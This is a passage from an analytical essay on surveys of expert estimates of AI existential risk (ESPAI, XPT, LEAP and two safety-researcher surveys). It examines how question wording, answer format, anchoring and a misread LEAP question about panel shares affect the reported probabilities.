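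| ESPAI, long-run outcomes | "Extremely bad (e.g. human extinction)" | High-level machine intelligence | The long run | Such machines exist at some point |
| Clarke and colleagues, 2020 | Extinction, or permanent and drastic loss of potential | Any avoidable failure in developing, using or governing AI | None | None |
| Bensinger, 2021, misalignment | Future's value "drastically less than it could have been" | AI not doing what the people deploying it intended | None | None |
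| XPT, extinction | Fewer than 5,000 people left | AI | By 2100 | None |
| XPT, global catastrophe | More than 10% of people die within five years | AI | By 2100 | None |
| LEAP, global catastrophe | More than 10% of people die within five years | AI, directly | By 2030, 2050 or 2100 | Slow or rapid progress to 2030 |
| Delphi study | Over a million deaths, or comparable harm | One of 24 AI risks | Five years | Business as usual, or some mitigation |
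| Summit survey, 2026 | Extinction or permanent disempowerment | Anything | Before 2100 | None |
| Evan Hubinger, 2026 | Human extinction | AI | Ten years | None |

Extinction by 2100 can't be more likely than extinction at any time, and for the same reason, the answer to one question can't be higher than the answer to the other in several other pairs.

| Should get the higher answer, or an equal one | Should get the lower answer | Why |
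|---|---|---|
| ESPAI, main version | ESPAI, version with a deadline | The deadline leaves out later disasters |
| ESPAI, main version | ESPAI, loss-of-control version | Loss of control is only one route to disaster |
| ESPAI, main version | XPT, extinction | ESPAI adds disempowerment and later dates |
| ESPAI, main version | Hubinger's estimate | ESPAI adds disempowerment and later dates |
| Clarke and colleagues, 2020 | Bensinger, 2021, misalignment | The 2020 question adds misuse and war |

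For other pairs of questions, a consistent person could give either one the higher probability. The summit survey covers every cause but stops at 2100, while ESPAI's main version covers only AI but has no deadline.

A person's estimate can depend on what they assume about future safety work. Scott Alexander's *Updated Look At Long-Term AI Risks* reports that the median in the 2020 survey was about 10%, but rose to 25% when respondents assumed that effective altruists and similar communities did no further work on AI safety. An insider who assumes her lab's safety work will continue could therefore give a different estimate from an academic who doesn't, even if they agree about everything else.

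Comparing answers to different questions is most useful when the narrower question gets the higher probability. Hubinger gave over 10% to extinction within ten years, while the median author in the December 2024 ESPAI gave 10% to extinction or disempowerment at any time. Hubinger's question was much narrower, so his answer should have been lower if he shared the median author's views. Because it was higher, he is almost certainly more worried than that author was.

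When one group gives a lower probability on a narrower question, it is harder to tell whether the groups disagree. Superforecasters in the XPT gave a median of 0.38% for AI-caused extinction by 2100. The median for ESPAI's main version was 5%, but that question also counted disempowerment and set no deadline, which could explain some of the gap. The deadline probably explains little of it, because the ESPAI version with a 100-year limit also had a median of 5%. The rest would come from counting disempowerment and from real disagreement. According to Scientific American, headlines in January 2024 mentioned only AI wiping out humanity, which made the two results look more comparable than they are.

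### What happened when ESPAI changed the wording?

In 2023, Grace and colleagues randomly assigned respondents one of the three versions of the extinction question. The three groups should therefore have held nearly the same views, so a large difference in their answers would have to come from the wording.

| Version | People | Median | Mean | Answered at least 10% |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Main | 1,321 | 5% | 16.2% | 47% |
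| Loss of control | 661 | 10% | 19.4% | 51% |
| Next 100 years | 655 | 5% | 14.4% | 41% |

The loss-of-control version drew higher answers than the main version, even though it describes only one of the ways AI could cause the disaster. A person who gave 10% to loss of control and 5% to AI by any route would contradict herself, since every future that counts toward the 10% also counts toward the 5%. But each respondent saw only one version, and two different people can give those answers without either being inconsistent.

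The result still suggests that respondents did not have settled probabilities for both events. If they had, the people who saw the main version would have given answers at least as high on average as those who saw the loss-of-control version, apart from chance. The loss-of-control mean was 3.2 points higher, a gap that would happen by chance less than one time in a hundred. The order was the same in the 2022 survey, when the means were 20.5% for loss of control and 15.7% for the main version.

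The wording probably changed what people thought about. Psychologists have found that a specific story can seem more likely than a general description that includes it, an error called the conjunction fallacy. The phrase "human inability to control" AI suggests one such story, while "future AI advances" leaves people to think of their own. Some respondents may also have thought they were supposed to assume that humans can't control AI, which would justify a higher answer.

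The medians exaggerate the effect, as they did when the main question's median doubled between editions. The 3-point difference in means better shows how much one phrase can change the answers. A gap of that size between two studies with different wordings is weak evidence that their respondents disagree.

Adding the 100-year deadline lowered the mean by about a tenth. Either AI authors expect most of the danger to come within a century, or those who saw the deadline paid it little attention. In the 2020 survey of safety researchers, a 50-year limit roughly halved the mean. The shorter limit could explain the larger drop, but the respondents also answered the question with and without the limit, which would have drawn attention to the difference.

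The question's format had a larger effect than either change of wording. When respondents divided 100% among five long-run outcomes, they gave "extremely bad" a mean of 9%, well below the means for all three direct questions. One would expect a higher figure, because the question assumes that high-level machine intelligence exists and "extremely bad" could include disasters short of extinction. Perhaps dividing a fixed total reminds people to leave room for good outcomes, which they may not consider when asked only about extinction.

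### Would experts give lower estimates as odds?

Ezra Karger and colleagues found a far larger effect in an experiment they reported in 2023 with the results of the XPT. Their participants were college graduates, not experts. Those who gave the chance of human extinction by 2100 as a percentage had a median estimate of 5%. Those who gave it as odds of 1 in some number, with examples of unlikely events such as being struck by lightning, had a median estimate of 1 in 15 million.

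The percentage is 750,000 times as high, as Yarrow Bouchard (2025) points out in *A major flaw in the Forecasting Research Institute’s “Longitudinal Expert AI Panel” survey*. (Grace and colleagues describe the question as being about AI, while Bouchard describes it as being about extinction in general.)

The experiment changed the format and added examples at the same time, so it can't show which mattered more. Examples of tiny probabilities may have made tiny answers seem normal. The percentage format may also have raised the other group's answers, if people treated 1% as the lowest sensible choice. Testing each format with and without examples would have separated the two effects.

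It is unclear whether experts would react the same way. Grace and colleagues suggest that AI researchers' expertise and quantitative training might reduce the effect. They also argue that researchers who had thought more about AI risk gave higher estimates, so further examples of risks would be unlikely to lower their answers radically. This argument is weak, because those researchers also answered in percentages and may never have considered their estimates as odds.

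An employee of the Forecasting Research Institute, writing in a personal capacity, gave a better reason to expect a smaller effect. Most experts in the XPT already had considered views on the risks, so the format would probably change their answers less. The employee also expected superforecasters to cope better than the public because they have more practice with probabilities.

But other questions in ESPAI show that wording can change AI researchers' answers a great deal. In 2023, respondents gave machines a 50% chance of being able to do every task by 2047, but the same chance of being able to do every occupation only by 2116. Occupations consist largely of tasks, so the dates should be close. Grace and colleagues mention other possible reasons for the 69-year gap. For example, the people asked about occupations had first considered several specific jobs.

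Researchers' answers also depended on whether they were asked for a date or a probability. Those asked for the year when there would be a 50% chance that machines could do all tasks put it 17 years away, while the probabilities others gave for fixed years implied 34 years.

Differences in how people react to a question's format could create a false gap between groups. A lab safety researcher who has repeated the same estimate for years would probably give it in any format. A recruiter at the same lab who has never settled on a number might react more like the public. If so, a survey that asked for odds would make the researcher look far more worried than the recruiter, while one that asked for percentages might show little difference. A LEAP author said in a reply to Bouchard that the panel includes tests of such effects.

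### Did earlier estimates influence the XPT?

The organisers of the XPT gave participants background material that listed seven earlier estimates of AI risk: four of 5%, and one each of 10%, "0 to 10%" and 0.05%. Seeing a number can pull people's own estimates toward it, which psychologists call anchoring.

One reader of the results suspected that the experts, whose median estimate for the probability of AI-caused extinction by 2100 was 3%, had stayed close to 5% because they anchored on a list of estimates. The reader thought superforecasters were better at resisting such biases and may have noticed that most of the listed estimates came from effective altruists, who could share the same mistakes. If so, the large gap between the two groups partly reflects how easily the list influenced each of them.

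However, both groups had access to the same list of earlier estimates, so anchoring can explain the gap only if it affected experts more. Experts who had already thought hard about AI risk should have been harder to influence. The 5% estimate might also recur in the list because many informed people believe it. ESPAI's question includes no earlier estimates, and its median was also 5%, although some respondents may have heard about the survey's previous results.

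Participants also disagreed about whether the list raised or lowered people's estimates. One who put the risk of extinction from AI at 22% thought that many others had treated the philosopher Toby Ord's estimate of 10% as the most pessimistic respectable view and hadn't wanted to go higher. If so, anchoring could have made the most worried people's answers too low.

Another participant recalled that about an eighth of his group had used the philosopher Joe Carlsmith's method of multiplying the probabilities of a chain of steps, with their own numbers. He speculated that the method tends to produce answers near 5% because people choose moderate probabilities for each step. For instance, six steps at 60% each give a little under 5%. If he is right, the shared method would influence people's estimates even if they ignored the figures on the list.

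Giving the list to a random half of the participants would have shown how much it affected their estimates. Without such a test, anchoring is a reason to put less weight on the exact medians, but it does not convincingly explain why experts' estimates were nearly eight times superforecasters'.

### Is a share of the panel a probability?

One question in LEAP's first report described slow, moderate and rapid AI progress, and asked "what percent of LEAP panelists will choose" each scenario at the end of 2030 as the best match for what had happened. The average expert's answer for rapid progress was 23%. The Forecasting Research Institute first reported this as a 23% chance of rapid progress, although the question had asked for a share of panelists.

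In November 2025, Bouchard objected that a predicted share of votes isn't a probability. A forecaster who expects a candidate to win 55% of the vote may think the candidate is almost certain to win. Similarly, someone could expect 23% of the panel to choose "rapid" and be either very sure or very unsure of that prediction.

*Explaining a subtle but important error in the LEAP survey*, by the pseudonymous blogger titotal, illustrates the difference with an imagined forecaster who sees a 23% chance of rapid progress. She thinks the panel would have a 90% chance of recognising rapid progress if it happened, and a 20% chance of choosing "rapid" by mistake if progress were slower. She should therefore put the chance that the panel chooses "rapid" at 36%, with 21 points from correct choices and 15 from mistakes.

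The same arithmetic applies to the share of panelists who choose "rapid". LEAP scored answers by squared error, so a forecaster's best answer is the average share they expect. That average is *pa* + (1 − *p*)*b*, where *p* is the probability of rapid progress, *a* is the share who would choose "rapid" if it happened, and *b* is the share who would choose it otherwise. An answer of 23% could therefore reflect different values of *p*, depending on *a* and *b*.

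| Would choose "rapid" if it happened | Would choose "rapid" otherwise | Implied probability of rapid progress |
|---|---|---|
| 100% | 0% | 23% |
| 95% | 5% | 20% |
| 90% | 10% | 16% |
| 90% | 20% | 4% |

A person's answer of 23% equals her probability of rapid progress only if she expects the panel to be unanimous and correct. If she expects a fifth of the panel to choose "rapid" whatever happens, she could answer 23% and still think rapid progress very unlikely.

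Few people would do this calculation in the middle of a long survey. One superforecaster admitted that he had misread the question, and titotal thinks many others probably did too. Nobody can tell from the answers how respondents read the question, but if most gave their own probability of rapid progress, the institute's original description may have been roughly right by accident.

By 2 December, the institute had corrected the report and its online summary to say that the average expert expects 23% of panelists to choose the rapid scenario. It defended the question itself, arguing that people in 2030 may disagree about which scenario came true, but a prediction about the panel can be checked and rewarded. Karger also argued that the panel's judgement is more reliable than one person's. If a stubborn panelist would describe any future as rapid, it is more useful to ask him what his peers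 will say than what he thinks.

titotal replied that this doesn't reveal what Bob believes about AI. Someone who expects half the panel to choose "rapid" may think that rapid progress is as likely as not, or may think that the panelists will answer at random. The best solution would be to ask people for their own probability and then ask a separate question about the panel, which is close to what titotal recommends.

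Bouchard also thought the slow scenario, in which household robots can load a dishwasher, for example, was too ambitious to be the lowest option. Respondents had no option for AI progress stalling, so the choices might have nudged them toward expecting more progress. One of the report's authors replied that people who expected less could still choose "slow" as the best match, and that some panelists thought AI had already reached that scenario.

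The dispute concerns one of 18 questions, and titotal accepts that it doesn't undermine the rest of the report. But it affects attempts to combine LEAP's scenarios with its later estimates of catastrophic risk. Treating 23% as the chance of rapid progress puts the panel's overall risk of a global catastrophe by 2100 at at least 4%. If the true chance of rapid progress were 4%, as in the last row of the table, that minimum would fall to a little over 2%. The dispute also complicates comparisons between groups. LEAP's industry and policy staff gave a higher median for rapid progress than its computer scientists, but this may reflect different expectations of the panel rather than of AI.

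The median expert in the 2016 ESPAI gave an extremely catastrophic outcome a 5% chance. It is easy to mistake this probability for a share of people, as Alexander does in *Updated Look At Long-Term AI Risks* when he writes that 5% of the experts predicted such an outcome.

### Why did the narrower safety survey get higher answers?

In two surveys of safety researchers, Clarke and colleagues' 2020 question was broader than Bensinger's 2021 question about misalignment, so it should have received estimates at least as high. Its estimates were lower, with a mean of 23% compared with 40% and a median of 10% compared with 30%. If answers varied as much in 2020 as in 2021, the gap between the means is about three standard errors, so chance is unlikely to explain it.

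Much of the gap in the means comes from who answered, especially MIRI's staff. But without them and the people who named no employer, the 2021 median is still well above the 2020 median. Six of the remaining 22 respondents in 2021 answered 10% or less, compared with at least half of the 2020 respondents. If half of all safety researchers would give such low answers, a random sample of 22 would include six or fewer of those researchers about one time in 40. Either the 2020 survey reached less worried people even outside MIRI, which is plausible given the organisations it included, or the difference in questions affected the answers.

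Bensinger pointed to the answer format. His respondents wrote their own numbers, while those in 2020 chose from a list that began at 0.0001% and had 14 options below 10% but only two above 90%. The middle option was 20%, rather than the 50% of an evenly spaced list. Having so many low options could make a low answer seem normal. He doubted that listing the low numbers first mattered much, although he had to scroll down three pages on his screen to reach 65%.

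Respondents may also have understood the events differently. One of the 2020 survey's organisers suggested that a future "drastically less" valuable than it could have been sounds more likely than an existential catastrophe, even though the two were meant to be almost the same. Some respondents may have taken "existential catastrophe" to mean extinction, although the definition they were given included futures in which humanity survives but uses AI so poorly that it never comes close to its potential.

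A reader commenting on *Survey on AI existential risk scenarios*, the organisers' summary of the 2020 results, complained that the survey's definition combined the risk of using AI too much with the risk of using it too little. The reply defended combining them but conceded that the instructions should have made this clear. Respondents who missed that the definition covered both risks were answering a narrower question than the organisers intended, which would help explain their low estimates.

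Bensinger also wondered whether his own reputation had raised the 2021 answers. He worked at MIRI, and respondents knew that he considered the risk high. Some had followed an online discussion in which he argued this, so they may have been persuaded or reluctant to contradict him. The 2021 results can't show how large this effect was, because everyone received the survey from him or someone passing it on for him.

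Comments on the 2021 survey show how much a respondent's answer could depend on how they read the question. One respondent at FHI gave 50% for misalignment but said the answer would be more like 15% on the most plausible narrow reading. Another at FHI gave 56%, or about 38% if the question was meant literally. Using these two lower answers would shrink the gap between the mean at OpenAI and the mean at the organisations other than MIRI from about 10 percentage points to 6 or 7.
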